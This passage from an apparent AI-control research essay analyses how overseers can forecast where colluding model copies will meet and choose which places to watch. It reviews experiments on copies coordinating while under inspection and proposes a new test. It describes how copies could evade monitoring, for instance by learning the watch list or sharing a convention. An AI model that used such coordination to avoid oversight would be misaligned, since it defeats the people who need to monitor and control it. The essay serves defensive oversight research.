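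Suppose there are 100 places and the overseer can watch ten. If the overseer samples the copies and then chooses the watch list, the copies meet unwatched at most 2.5% of the time. If the overseer instead watches ten places at random and says so in advance, every place is equally risky, so the copies can all go to the most obvious one and meet unwatched 90% of the time.

Random checks are therefore a poor substitute for a forecast. The weights and the prompt fix the copies' probabilities before the copies run, so the overseer can measure them first. The overseer loses this advantage if the copies learn what is on the list, so the overseer should keep the list out of anything the copies can read, and sample again if it leaks.

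An overseer with a model's weights can sample the finished model to see what it learned, without repeating the training. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) objects that outsiders generally can't predict the conventions that learned agents share, but its argument concerns an observer "unable to resimulate the learning process". The objection is stronger when an outside investigator can't run the model, or when the copies have developed a convention among themselves since deployment.

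### What experiments on models have tested

No published experiment appears to have tested copies that try both to meet and to avoid a watcher they know about. In the wiki game, Tan and colleagues forbade copies to share answers but didn't tell them anybody was checking. Sinishaw and colleagues included games between opposing teams but scored the teams' combined payoff, which doesn't measure how well one team evades the other.

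The wiki game's rule against sharing suggests that disapproval can change where copies go. In groups of 16, Qwen3-8B's seekers and holders chose the same title 27% of the time with the rule and 53% without it. The rule seems to have affected which titles they chose more than whether they posted. Gemma's copies matched more often with the rule (58%) than without it (48%). So an overseer can't assume that copies will scatter when they know somebody objects. A watcher might also affect them differently from a rule.

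In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) studied a game in which copies of a model passed text to each other. Most of the seven models they tested coordinated much less well when told that somebody would inspect their text, although one remained nearly perfect. The copies didn't have to choose a place to meet, so we can infer little about watch lists from this result.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) comes closest to testing a model against a watcher who can predict it. In each round, a model chose a hiding place, and a program that knew the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. A model that chose each place with equal probability would have lost about 14% of rounds. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lost 24.5% before being trained to follow instructions and 69.0% after Meta's instruction training. Three other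 training methods gave loss rates between 46.9% and 66.8%.

The models were given the earlier rounds, so they had some chance to detect that the seeker kept finding them. The smaller models showed the same pattern, rising from 33.1% before the extra training to between 56.5% and 77.6% after it. When West and Potts asked for a random number from 0 to 10, the trained models strongly favoured 7.

A watcher who can check only one place would do very well against a model like this. If two copies each chose the watched place 69% of the time, they would meet unwatched at most 10% of the time, even if all their other choices fell on a single place. The general upper limit on unwatched meetings, with one place watched, is 25%. But these models date from 2024, and each hid without a partner to find. Newer models may randomise better, and a copy trying to meet a partner has a reason to randomise less.

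Researchers could run the missing experiment with the wiki game. Some groups of copies would get a prompt with a sentence saying that an overseer checks ten pages of its choice, and others would get the same prompt without that sentence. The overseer would choose the pages by sampling separate copies that had also read the sentence. Comparing the groups would show whether expecting a watcher makes copies meet less often overall. If clearly more than 2.5% of pairs met on unwatched pages, either the forecast was wrong or the copies' choices weren't independent.
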